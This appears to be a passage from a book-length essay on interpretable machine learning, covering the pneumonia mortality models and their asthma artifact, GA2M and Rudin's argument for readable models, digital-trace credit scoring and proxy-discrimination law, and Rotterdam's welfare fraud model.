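The researchers had the records of 14,199 adults who entered 78 American hospitals with pneumonia in 1987 and 1988. About 11 percent of them died. The researchers chose 46 features that a doctor would normally know when making the decision, such as age, heart rate, blood tests, X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. They trained programs on 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352.

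The project's clinicians wanted no more than about 1 percent of the patients rated "low risk" to die. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes how a program that learned if-then rules met this requirement. When the program treated a death in the low-risk group as no worse than an unnecessary admission, its rules put 99 percent of the test patients in that group, and 422 of them died. When it treated a death as 30 times worse, its rules put 35 percent in the group, and 15 died. The second set made far more mistakes overall because it rated many survivors as high risk, but it was the one a hospital could use. A reader could learn that the team had chosen the number 30 only from a process explanation, not from the finished rules.

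*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared this program with seven other methods, including a neural network with about 600 weights. The rule-based models had between 90 and 427 rules each, too many for anyone to simulate, but a doctor could read and judge any single rule.

According to one rule, people with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. Neither of these papers mentions it. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the 1997 comparison, described it with a new team in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). The paper explains that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, asthmatics are at much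 higher risk.

The neural network was the most accurate model, and the researchers were certain that it had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining the network without the asthma feature, but they decided against using the network on patients because they could not tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received especially aggressive treatment, which could have led the network to rate pregnancy as protective. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct that by changing a single weight from negative to positive, or to zero.

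### Why a true pattern was dangerous

The models estimated how likely patients were to die with the care hospitals usually gave them. A doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know how likely that patient is to die there. Suppose 5 percent of asthmatics die in intensive care but 25 percent would die at home, and the figures for other patients are 11 and 14 percent. The hospital records contain only the first figure for each group. A model trained on them will rate asthmatics as the safer group, and a hospital that follows it will send them home first.

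Testing would not have revealed the problem. The test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care, so the asthma rule made predictions about them more accurate. Removing the rule would probably have lowered the test score.

Cooper and colleagues knew that their records covered only people in hospital, so they had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They noted that the ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, which would be unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home. Someone who read this account would know that the assumption might fail, but not for which patients. The readable asthma rule identified one such group, but seeing the danger also required knowing where the data came from.

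### A model made of curves

Caruana and colleagues went back to the same records with a newer kind of model, a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M. It works much like a credit scorecard, but instead of setting points for a few bands per feature, the training program learns a whole curve. The formula is:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

- E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p.
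- g converts that probability into log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value.
- β₀ is the starting score. For these patients it is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10 percent risk.
- fⱼ is the curve for one feature. For each value of the feature, it gives the points to add or subtract.
- fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. A person can read it as a heat map, a grid in which colors stand for points.

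In logistic regression every fⱼ is a straight line, but here it can bend, jump or turn back. The curve for age is flat at about −0.27 until 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point. If all other features contribute nothing, an 86-year-old with one point for fever has a score of −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, which corresponds to a 30 percent risk of death. A 40-year-old with the same fever has a score of −1.47, which corresponds to 19 percent.

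The program builds the curves from small decision trees, each of which corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. The imaginary lender's 500 trees mix income with payment history, so nobody can separate the effects of the two. In a GA2M, each tree in the first stage of training may use only one feature, so the program can merge all the trees about age into one curve. It then searches the remaining errors for pairs of features that matter in combination. It kept 10 of the 1,035 pairs that the 46 features form, so the model consists of 56 graphs. The researchers repeated the training on 100 random samples of the data and used the variation between the results to draw error bars.

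A doctor can read each graph separately, since a higher value always means more risk. The graph for asthma showed that the new model had also learned to rate asthma as protective. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the graph or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it does not distort the average prediction, because the program shifts every graph to average zero over the training patients.

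Neither repair fully fixes the model. Deleting the graph makes the model wrongly treat asthma as harmless. To redraw it, the expert must decide how many points to give asthma, which can't be determined from the hospital records. Some of asthma's influence may also remain through another feature, which counts how many of ten chronic conditions, including asthma, a patient has. Removing the asthma feature and retraining instead may shift the pattern into the curves for related features, such as wheezing.

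### How accurate the readable model was

Caruana and colleagues also trained models to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. The dataset for this task was much larger, with 195,901 patients for training, 100,823 for testing and 3,956 features. The table gives each model's AUC, which for pneumonia is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

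| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost (many simple models added together) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The GA2M did better than both of the less readable models on pneumonia and practically tied with the best model on hospital readmission. The comparison does not include a neural network, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract published by AAAS, states that the new model is as accurate on the pneumonia data as the best neural networks from the 1990s.

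It is less clear how much accuracy the original team gave up by rejecting the network. Caruana and colleagues put its lead over logistic regression at about 0.02 on these records, but on another pneumonia dataset the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. The 1997 study instead measured what share of the patients predicted to survive actually died. By that measure, all eight methods were within one percentage point of each other, and none differed from logistic regression by a statistically reliable amount.

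### Curves that experts could and could not explain

The GA2M contained other odd patterns, including two that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause as with asthma, that these patients may get care earlier and more aggressively. If an investigation confirmed this, they would remove or redraw the graphs.

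The heart rate graph was strange in a different way. It showed high risk for very slow and very fast hearts but no difference in risk between rates from 40 to 120. The researchers found no patients in that range in the data, while 91 percent had a recorded rate of zero. They concluded that zero stood for a heart rate that was normal or had not been measured. According to a note in the earlier 1997 study, the company that compiled the records entered zero for both normal and missing values, which medical knowledge alone would not have revealed.

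Caruana and colleagues could only speculate about some details. The risk jumps slightly at 67, perhaps because many people at that time retired at about 65, which could have affected their health insurance and how soon they saw a doctor. It jumps again at 86, which they found harder to explain. They suggest that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently or that the jump is an accident of the model. They propose training on other samples to see whether it persists, which could show whether the jump is real but not what causes it.

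Selbst and Barocas identify three things that allowed experts to recognize the asthma rule as a mistake. The feature meant something to them, they already knew how asthma and pneumonia are related, and they could tell a story that accounted for the error. The model supplied only the meaningful feature. Its data did not include patients' hospital treatment, so no graph could have shown that intensive care was the reason for the rule.

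Selbst and Barocas then imagine that the model had relied on skin cancer instead of asthma. A doctor knows of no obvious link between skin cancer and pneumonia. If the graph showed a lower risk for people with skin cancer, the reason might be that they see doctors more often and get treated for pneumonia sooner. The rule would be as dangerous as the one about asthma. The lower risk might also reflect some unknown biological fact, in which case deleting the rule would make the model worse. The doctor could read the graph and edit it in seconds, but would have no basis for deciding whether to edit it. Selbst and Barocas think it would be wrong to simply dismiss such a rule as an accident of the data.

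Expert review is also limited because people mostly question what surprises them. The GA2M also rated cancer as a major risk, and Caruana and colleagues readily offered several explanations, such as drugs that weaken the immune system. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers tested them no more than their guess about retirement. A false pattern that fits what doctors expect could pass review in the same way. Selbst and Barocas admit that, before they checked, they disagreed about whether the wolves or the huskies had been photographed in snow, so a mistake in the other direction would have seemed just as easy to explain.

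Review also becomes harder as models grow. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) insisted that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it, even if it was trained on a million patients and has an AUC of 0.95. That is realistic with 56 graphs, but the model for returns to hospital has 4,456, and Caruana and colleagues accept that experts cannot examine so many carefully. They suggest sorting the graphs by importance, or showing only those that matter most for a particular patient. But a dangerous rule about a rare condition has little effect on overall accuracy, so it could rank near the bottom of the sorted list. A doctor who saw only the factors that raised a patient's predicted risk would also miss a rule like the one about asthma, which lowers it.

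### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who had also reanalyzed the COMPAS score, later turned the pneumonia team's choice into a general principle. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that organizations making high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read, instead of complex models with separate explanations.

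Rudin argues that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases, because if it matched the model perfectly, the organization could use the explanation and discard the model. Readable models also help people combine a score with other information. COMPAS, for example, does not take into account how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to allow for this, but Rudin suspects that many do not know about the omission. Complicated scores are also more prone to clerical errors. If staff get 1 percent of the COMPAS entries wrong, about three in four questionnaires will contain at least one mistake.

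Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful features such as age or past convictions. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Readable results helped the team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved accuracy much more than the choice of algorithm did.

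Rudin's best-known example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. A program called CORELS found these rules by looking for the list that makes this sum as small as possible:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

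If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1 percent of the cases. CORELS uses mathematical shortcuts to rule out most of the possible lists, since checking them all would take far too long, and it found the best list in under a minute. On the Florida data that ProPublica used, the three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. That comparison alone proves little about machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, but Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted reoffending no better than readable ones.

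The main objection, made by Selbst and Barocas, is that a complex world may require complex models, which can detect subtle patterns that a simple one would miss. Rudin replies that if a pattern matters enough to improve predictions, a readable model might find it too. In medicine, even a small loss of accuracy can matter. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, tested 11 models on a later group of 2,287 patients, some of whom had been treated at home. A neural network again did best, and they concluded that small improvements in predicting such a common and expensive disease would probably make care significantly better and more efficient.

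Caruana and colleagues' results support both sides of the debate over whether readable models must be less accurate. Logistic regression was clearly worse than LogitBoost at predicting returns to hospital, so the older methods did force a choice between accuracy and readability. The GA2M removed that conflict, but only with 4,456 graphs. Rudin allows the meaning of "interpretable" to vary from field to field, and this model meets a generous definition but not the standard of simulatability. Rudin also accepts that deep learning has a large advantage with images, where a readable model is harder to define, though some readability may be possible there without losing accuracy.

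*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) maintains that current algorithms can find short sets of rules about as accurate as black boxes. It also reports that simplified additive models, whose curves consist of flat steps, are now the most common type in financial risk scoring, so lenders, at least, do not seem to find the drawbacks of readable models too great. Such a model is close to an old-fashioned scorecard, except that a program has learned the bands and points.

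Rudin proposes a law banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. They would have to try those methods, and many lack the time and expertise to do so. Either law would address inscrutability, but it wouldn't help a doctor who can read a rule about skin cancer and doesn't know what to make of it.

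### Readable models that stay secret

A model can be simple enough to read and still be secret. Rudin notes that COMPAS, judging by its documentation, would be interpretable if its owner published it. Companies have a financial reason to keep such models secret, because nobody would pay for each prediction from a published model that fits on an index card.

Zhong and colleagues want to make it easier for companies to use readable models without revealing them. They worry that firms will otherwise prefer black boxes, since a competitor could reconstruct a readable model faster from honest explanations than from counterfactuals. Their method, Faithful Defense, slows this reconstruction by adding conditions to the explanation. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. It could tell a 19-year-old applicant that it refuses people aged 20 or younger with an income below $5,000.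 The program chooses extra conditions that fit the applicant but as few other people in the data as possible, so each explanation reveals little about the rest of the model.

The researchers call an explanation faithful if it includes every condition of a rule that led to the refusal, even if it adds others. They point out that the lender could have split its rule into one for people up to 20 and another for older people without changing any decisions. The statement is therefore true, and everyone it describes would be refused. But the applicant will naturally conclude that age counted against them, when only income did. If they reapply at 21 with the same income, the lender will still refuse.

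## Phone type, e-mail address and web browser as grounds for lending and hiring

The rules about suede shoes and skin cancer were thought experiments, but companies have found patterns almost as odd in real records. At a German online shop, customers who mistyped their e-mail address while registering were nearly six times as likely as others to leave the bill unpaid. Customer-service and sales staff who had taken a job test in Firefox or Chrome kept their jobs longer than those who had used Safari or Internet Explorer. These patterns are easy to understand, but it is much harder to say why they hold, or whether a lender or an employer should act on them.

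### Ten traces left by online shoppers

*On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018) studies 270,399 purchases from a furniture shop between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop sends the goods first and gives customers 14 days to pay, so each order is a small loan, about €318 on average. If a customer ignores three reminders, the shop passes the claim to a debt collection agency, and the researchers count this as a default.

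For 254,808 of the purchases, the shop had a score from a credit bureau, a company that compiles people's payment histories. It also had ten facts that any website can collect at almost no cost. Nine of them clearly separated better payers from worse ones:

| Trace | A group that defaulted less | A group that defaulted more |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Desktop computer: 0.74% | Mobile phone: 2.14% |
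| Operating system | Macintosh: 0.69% | Android: 1.79% |
| E-mail provider | T-Online: 0.51% | Yahoo: 1.96% |
| Route to the shop | Partner site, such as a price comparison: 0.64% | Paid advertisement: 1.11% |
| Time of order | 6 p.m. to midnight: 0.85% | Midnight to 6 a.m.: 1.97% |
| Customer's name in the e-mail address | Yes: 0.82% | No: 1.24% |
| Number in the e-mail address | No: 0.84% | Yes: 1.41% |
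| Name and postal address typed in lower case | No: 0.84% | Yes: 2.14% |
| E-mail address mistyped at first | No: 0.88% | Yes: 5.09% |

The tenth, whether the customer had blocked tracking, made little difference. Default rates differed more across combinations. Mac users with a T-Online address defaulted 0.36 percent of the time. Android users with a Yahoo address defaulted 4.30 percent of the time, more than the 2.69 percent rate among the 10 percent of customers whom the bureau rated worst.

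Berg and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, as Caruana and colleagues did for pneumonia. They repeatedly fitted formulas to one half of the purchases and tested them on the other. The bureau's score had an AUC of 0.680, the ten traces 0.688, and both together 0.728. The combination was more accurate because the traces and the bureau's score are only weakly correlated.

Another 15,591 purchases came from people whose credit history was too short for a bureau score. For them the traces had an AUC of 0.683, about the same as the bureau score's AUC for everyone else. A lender that refuses to use such data may therefore have nothing to judge these people by. In the journal version, Berg and colleagues (2020) also state that digital traces affect access to credit and reduce default rates.

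The records omit the customers the shop considered riskiest, because it combined the bureau's score with the digital traces and turned away anyone with a predicted default risk above 10 percent. Wang (2019), in *Discussion of “On the Rise of FinTechs”*, found the evidence convincing but raised minor issues about sample selection and whether the results apply to longer-term loans.

### A customer who orders at one in the morning

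The researchers' own formula adds up points for each trace, as a credit scorecard does, and the total is the log odds of default. It starts at −4.92, a default risk of 0.7 percent, for someone who follows a paid advertisement in the evening, uses a Windows desktop computer and has an address at the German provider Gmx. Suppose a customer instead orders from an Android phone (+1.05) at 1 a.m. (+0.80), has a Yahoo address (+0.75) and types everything in lower case (+0.76). The total is −1.56, a risk of 17.4 percent. A lender that used only this formula and kept the shop's limit of 10 percent would refuse this customer.

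| Single change | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone instead of Android phone | 13.1% | Refuse |
| Order at 9 a.m. | 11.1% | Refuse |
| Gmx address | 9.0% | Approve |
| Capital letters | 8.9% | Approve |
| Order at 9 p.m. | 8.6% | Approve |
| Windows desktop computer | 6.8% | Approve |

A truthful counterfactual explanation could be that the lender would have approved this customer's order if they had typed their name and address with capital letters. Few counterfactuals are easier to act on, since the customer could try again within a minute.

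A surrogate explanation does equally well. A linear surrogate fitted to the log odds would recover the formula's points exactly, because the formula is already a sum of separate effects. The customer could read that an Android phone multiplies the odds of default by 2.9 and a mistyped e-mail address by 5.3, and a regulator could check every number. But the customer would still not know why the use of capital letters helps predict whether someone will pay for a sofa.

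### Why the traces might predict default

Berg and colleagues suggest reasons for most of the patterns. They cite US research in which owning an Apple mobile device was one of the best predictors of a high income. People who buy at night or after clicking an advertisement may be more impulsive. T-Online addresses come with an internet package that tends to attract affluent customers. Between 10 and 15 percent of the defaults were frauds, and fraudsters often create many addresses by adding consecutive numbers to the same text. Other researchers had found that companies named after their owners perform better, apparently because the owners' reputations are at stake. Berg and colleagues think the same may be true of people who put their own name in their e-mail address.

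The researchers did not test these reasons directly. Their data contain no incomes and no measure of character, and they were not trying to establish a single cause for each pattern. Some of the reasons also fit only part of the data. Customers with iPhones defaulted less often than those with Android phones (1.80 against 2.53 percent), but more than twice as often as those with Windows desktop computers (0.74 percent). Income alone is unlikely to explain that. The researchers describe both Yahoo and Hotmail as free and mostly outdated, yet a Yahoo address adds 0.75 points and a Hotmail address only 0.35. Among customers without a bureau score, neither provider had a statistically reliable effect, although that group was much smaller.

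### Whether the patterns will last

If a lender told refused customers that it considered their use of capital letters, careless customers would soon type as neatly as careful ones, and the rule would stop working. Berg and colleagues expect this to happen with any trace that customers can imitate for free. A trace that is expensive to imitate, such as owning the newest phone, might become more informative, because fewer bad payers would imitate it. Berg and colleagues are more worried that people would watch everything they do online and become afraid to express their personality.

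The argument for keeping rules secret to prevent gaming is stronger for digital traces such as capitalization than for an ordinary rule about debt, because starting to use capital letters does not make anyone a safer borrower. A truthful counterfactual explanation based on such a trace helps the first people who receive it but makes the model less accurate for everyone after them.

Patterns can also fade without anyone trying to beat the system, for example when an e-mail provider gains or loses a certain kind of customer. The shop's records cover only 15 months, so they can't show much about this, but they do show that the traces predict more than unpaid furniture bills. Berg and colleagues looked at 17,645 cases in which a customer returned and the shop obtained a newer bureau score, usually more than a year after the first. Where the traces had predicted a default risk one percentage point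 higher than the bureau's score had, the bureau's score later fell by about 0.75 points on its 100-point scale, or by 0.28 points after allowing for the starting score. The traces had contained information that the bureau's score reflected only later, though these customers had no reason to suspect that anyone was judging their typing.

### How to test for a proxy

A trace could also correlate with a legally protected characteristic. People who grew up with a script that has no capital letters, such as Arabic, might type their names in lower case more often, and people with dyslexia might mistype an address more often. Berg and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no data on ethnicity or disability. They found the traces were about as accurate for women as for men, but equal accuracy doesn't show that the shop would refuse both at the same rate.

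*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) illustrates a statistical test for proxy discrimination with an imaginary bank. The bank predicts default from whether applicants have changed their last name and how many joint bank accounts they have, and each fact accounts for half of the variation in default. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, that variable accounts for all of the variation and the other two account for none. They had predicted default only because they indicate who is divorced, and American law forbids lenders to refuse people for their marital status.

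Berg and colleagues ran something close to this test for age, though for a different purpose. When they added the customer's age, region and month of purchase to a formula containing the traces and the bureau's score, the effect of a T-Online address shrank from −0.35 to −0.27. T-Online's customers are older than average, so part of this effect probably came from age. The effect of typing in lower case stayed at 0.74, so it did not come from age. The same check for ethnicity would require records that American lenders often lack.

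Finding a proxy does not settle whether a lender may use it. Under Fagan's approach, a lender choosing between two equally accurate models should use the one that depends less on proxies. If the fairer model is slightly less accurate, lawmakers could limit how strong proxies may be.

### The browser and the job test

The browser finding has much weaker support. It comes from Cornerstone OnDemand, which sells recruitment software. According to Government Executive's *People Who Use Firefox or Chrome Are Better Employees* (2015), first published in *The Atlantic*, the company analyzed about 50,000 people who had taken its 45-minute online assessment and then got a job. Those who took it in a browser such as Firefox or Chrome stayed in their jobs about 15 percent longer than those who used Safari or Internet Explorer, and also performed better. The difference was roughly the same on Macs and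 PCs. Marie Claire's *What your choice of Internet browser says about your work ethic* reports the same 15 percent but gives the sample as 30,000 people.

Michael Housman, the company's chief analytics officer, suggested that people who install a different browser are informed consumers who don't settle for the default. He acknowledged that the company had found nothing to suggest causality. The article does not mention any adjustment for age, employer or type of job. The company recorded which browser applicants used for the test, but not whether they had installed it. An applicant at a public library would have used whatever was on the computer. Everyone in the analysis had been hired, so it can't show how rejected applicants would have done.

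Cornerstone found that an applicant's browser had predictive value, but Housman said that the company's clients did not consider it when hiring because this would seem too intrusive. The German shop did use its customers' digital traces to decide who could pay later.

### When a good story is misleading

The same article on browsers also reports that people whose e-mail addresses included "boozy" or "sexy" made worse employees. The journalist thought it would be silly to reject someone for using the wrong browser, but that the e-mail finding deserved "swift and immediate judgment" and hardly needed data. Both findings came from the same company, with no more published evidence for the e-mail finding than for the browser finding, and the only difference was that the e-mail finding matched what the journalist already believed.

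Reasons are also easy to invent after the fact. Berg and colleagues mention a scoring model from the company Pentaquark that rejects applicants who write a lot about their souls on Facebook. The stated reason is that such people worry about what will happen in thirty years and neglect the fine print of everyday life. If the data had shown the opposite, someone could have argued that people who think thirty years ahead are careful with money.

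Selbst and Barocas still consider intuition valuable, because people can draw on a lifetime of experience while a model has only its training data. Intuition also lets people come up with rival explanations and debate which is more plausible. But it can make them reject valid patterns that seem unfamiliar. Selbst and Barocas quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on studies in which decision makers did worse than a formula even when they were given its score. They overruled the formula because they thought they knew more about the case, and they were wrong more often than not.

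Celar and Byrne found that the effect of explanations depends on how familiar people are with the subject. Their four experiments, with 731 participants, compared explanations of an app's decisions about alcohol and driving with explanations about chemical safety, which is unfamiliar to most people. When the app was right, people found explanations more helpful and made more accurate judgments in the familiar subject. When the app was wrong, they rated explanations as less helpful in the familiar subject than in the unfamiliar one. They seem to have compared the app's decisions with their own knowledge, which was harder to do with chemicals. A subject can be unfamiliar without being nonintuitive. A chemist could explain why a substance is dangerous, but there may be no expert who can explain the link between Yahoo addresses and unpaid bills.

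### Should a rule need an intuitive reason?

The legal scholar Pauline Kim would restrict models to features with an intuitive link to the outcome. Selbst and Barocas describe her proposal as making a rule that nobody can explain illegal if it also has a disparate impact. Kim suspects that the browser finding reflects either a hidden factor or coincidence. The Federal Reserve has similarly advised lenders that each feature should have a "nexus" with creditworthiness.

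This requirement might exclude very little in practice. Berg and colleagues gave a plausible reason for most of the traces, including names in e-mail addresses, without having to show that any of the reasons was true. Selbst and Barocas imagine an engineer who has to explain in court why a credit model uses social media data. Her company loses if she answers honestly that "the data says so", but it might win if she suggests that people with poor credit tend to have friends with poor credit, even though she knows she made up that reason afterward.

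James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich would instead make the user of the model prove that a strange rule isn't discriminatory. In their example, a hiring model selects applicants by musical taste, which is correlated with both job performance and membership in a protected group. If the employer can't explain the link with performance, a court should presume that the model is using musical taste as a proxy for group membership. This puts the burden on the party that has the model and the data. But Selbst and Barocas object that some unknown third factor could affect both musical taste and performance, so the lack of an explanation is not evidence of a proxy.

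Under Fagan's test, the employer could answer the presumption by adding group membership to the model and checking whether musical taste still predicts performance, which would be a better answer than telling a story. Fagan would leave the search for less discriminatory models to plaintiffs, because a company has little incentive to look hard for an alternative that would count against it. Plaintiffs can do this only if they get access to test data. In American lending, Kim's proposal also depends on disparate-impact claims, which the CFPB removed from Regulation B in July 2026.

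In their work on pneumonia and wolves, Caruana and colleagues and Ribeiro and colleagues looked for obviously wrong rules, so they would keep a rule that was merely puzzling. In their legal proposals, Kim, Grimmelmann and Westreich would discard a puzzling rule unless someone could defend it, and keep only the obviously reasonable rules by default. Selbst and Barocas point out that both approaches need a default because intuition cannot decide the puzzling cases.

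### Should a rule need a cause?

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that developers should look for robust mechanisms, especially causal ones. A credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers have higher incomes and repay more often, but nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy. Kroll thinks careful validation should lead developers to reject such a model, since borrowers could manipulate it by dressing up.

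Requiring lenders to use only factors that cause repayment would help their rules last. Handing out iPhones at random would probably not make people pay their bills, so a lender that followed this requirement would drop phone type, and with it a rule that people could exploit. But the requirement could also exclude much of the information lenders have always used. A missed payment last year is mostly a symptom of money trouble or carelessness, not the cause of a missed payment next year, and few people object to lenders using it.

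Causes can also be as strange as correlations. Suppose a shop offered payment by invoice at night to a random half of its customers, and found that the offer itself led people to buy things they later failed to pay for. Ordering at night would then be a proven cause of default. A nurse who shops after a late shift might still think it unfair to be refused for that reason, and it might still be unclear why ordering at night has this effect.

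### Is accuracy enough?

A lender could answer that it doesn't need reasons if its model predicts well. Employment law partly supports this. Selbst and Barocas explain that a hiring model can meet the legal requirement of being related to job performance if it is statistically valid and predicts something that clearly matters for the job, even if none of its features is obviously connected to the work.

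The shop's traces pass the usual statistical tests, but those tests used purchases from the same shop in the same months, so they can't show what happens once customers know the rules. Accuracy across a population also means little for any one person. Customers who mistyped their e-mail address had the highest default rate of any group in the table, but about 95 percent of them still paid. A lender that turned all 3,500 of them away would have avoided about 180 defaults and lost more than 3,300 customers who paid. An accurate model can also raise legal concerns, such as whether a less discriminatory one would have done as well.

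Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, takes a more relaxed view of what people need to judge a decision. People usually justify decisions by citing beliefs and goals, as when a judge gives a light sentence because the offender seemed remorseful. Zerilli argues that this is often enough for automated decisions too, provided that the explanation tracks how the system behaves. The refused customer could learn that the lender wanted to avoid unpaid bills and expected more of them from people who order at night on Android phones. That is enough detail for someone who thinks it wrong to judge people by their phones to object, but anyone who would accept the rule if there were a good reason for it still has to find out whether there is one.

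### What a process explanation has to contain

Selbst and Barocas would ask the developers to document their choices in a statement modeled on the environmental impact statement, which American law has required for major federal projects since 1970. An agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and then issues a final version. A similar statement for an algorithm would have to describe the choices the developers made, the options they rejected and why, and predict the effects of each option, including not building the system.

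Although the study by Berg and colleagues was not meant as such a statement, it gives an unusually full public account of data that a company used for credit decisions. Comparing it with the list shows how much a good description of a model can leave out.

| Subject | What the study provides | What a process explanation would add |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Default means transfer to a collection agency, which later recovers about 40 percent of the claims in full | Why the shop chose to avoid these cases, and how it weighed them against lost sales |
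| Data | Orders for which the shop requested a bureau score, from customers who passed its screening | What the shop knows about the people it turned away |
| Features | Ten traces and their effects | Which other features the shop considered, and why it rejected them |
| Tests | Accuracy by sex and by size of order | Refusal rates for different groups, with and without the traces |
| Use | Refusal above a predicted risk of 10 percent | Why 10 percent, and whether anyone reviews a refusal |

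The third column, like the suede lender's records, could change how a court sees a strange feature. Selbst and Barocas think it is clearly relevant if a feature reduced a model's disparate impact, but that a cost saving would need to be judged case by case. A rule that banned unexplained features whenever a model had any disparate impact could ban a feature that had reduced that impact. The records would also list the alternatives the developers knew about, which plaintiffs otherwise have to guess.

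Companies may not want to publish their strategy and values, even if they can keep the model secret. The EU's data protection law therefore doesn't require them to publish the assessments it demands for high-risk data processing, although they must consult the regulator if an assessment indicates a high risk to people's rights. In a lawsuit, the parties can obtain documents and question the engineers under oath. In both cases, the customer who was refused may never see the explanation.

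Kroll calls it remarkably common for organizations to build software that significantly affects people without documenting the process properly. Popular development methods contribute to this, because teams release an early version and keep revising both the product and its goals. Outsiders may have no fixed point at which to review the plan, and an assessment written at the start can soon be out of date. Kroll does not accept complexity as an excuse, because whoever deploys a system must have had some reason to think it suitable and can be required to state that reason and the evidence for it.

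A document can also describe a purpose that the organization later abandons. Selbst and Barocas cite Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which predicted the 400 people most likely to be involved in violent crime in a given year. When the city applied for funding, it said it would offer these people more social services, but it ended up only putting them under surveillance. The model could have been the same for either use, so a process explanation that covered only the model's development would have left out the change that mattered most to the people on the list.

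## Rotterdam's welfare fraud model and Amsterdam's replacement

European welfare agencies also use risk scores to choose whom to investigate. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture. The model ranked the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. Some of those investigated only had to show bank statements or proof of address, while others had home visits where investigators reportedly looked through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Some recipients lost part or all of their benefits over small errors.

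In 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published their analysis of how Rotterdam's welfare fraud model worked. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes their method. The journalists encountered all four kinds of opacity, starting with secrecy.

### Two years of records requests

*Gekleurde technologie* (2021), a report by the city's auditor, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, concluded that people called in for re-examination could not get a clear view of the algorithm's role in the invitation.

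The reporters sent freedom of information requests to governments across Europe. Rotterdam first released the code used to train the model, a list of features ranked by importance, performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists. After months of negotiation it also released the trained model, which none of the dozens of other cities the reporters contacted had done. It refused to release the training data, for privacy reasons, and sent charts of each feature instead. The reporters found the individual records behind the charts, without names or postcodes, in the code of the web page that held them. The city confirmed that it had disclosed the records by accident and asked the reporters to delete them, but they decided to keep them until publication. The records did not show which people had broken the rules.

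The next obstacle was the expertise needed to use the model, which was a file for the statistical programming language R. The reporters had to learn which facts in a record they could change independently. For example, a record that lists someone as a parent can't also list zero children. They found more than 130 such dependencies by studying the code and data, and ten outside experts reviewed their methods. A welfare recipient given the same files could have done little with them.

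### How 500 trees produce one score

Rotterdam trained the model on people it had already investigated, about half of whom had broken a rule. Like the program that produced the pneumonia curves, the model used gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another.

Suppose the program starts by giving everyone a risk of 50 percent. The first tree uses a few questions to sort people, and puts 100 of them in the same leaf, 70 of whom had broken a rule. Fifty percent was too low for this leaf, so the program adds a small amount, say 0.08, to the log odds of everyone in it, which raises their estimated risk to 52 percent. It then calculates the remaining errors and fits a second tree to them, which may use quite different questions. After 500 rounds, each person's score is the sum of 500 small numbers, converted to a value between 0 and 1.

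Each of Rotterdam's trees contained up to nine questions and so had up to ten leaves, for a total of at most 5,000. The imaginary lender's 500 trees had more leaves, but Rotterdam's model used far more features (315), and they interact. For instance, becoming a parent can change a man's score and a woman's by very different amounts.

The city ranked age as the most influential feature, with nearly three times the influence of the next. Such a ranking does not show whether younger or older people get higher scores, or which of a person's other characteristics make age matter more. Even the people who built the model would have had to run it to find out.

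### Comparing groups and altering records

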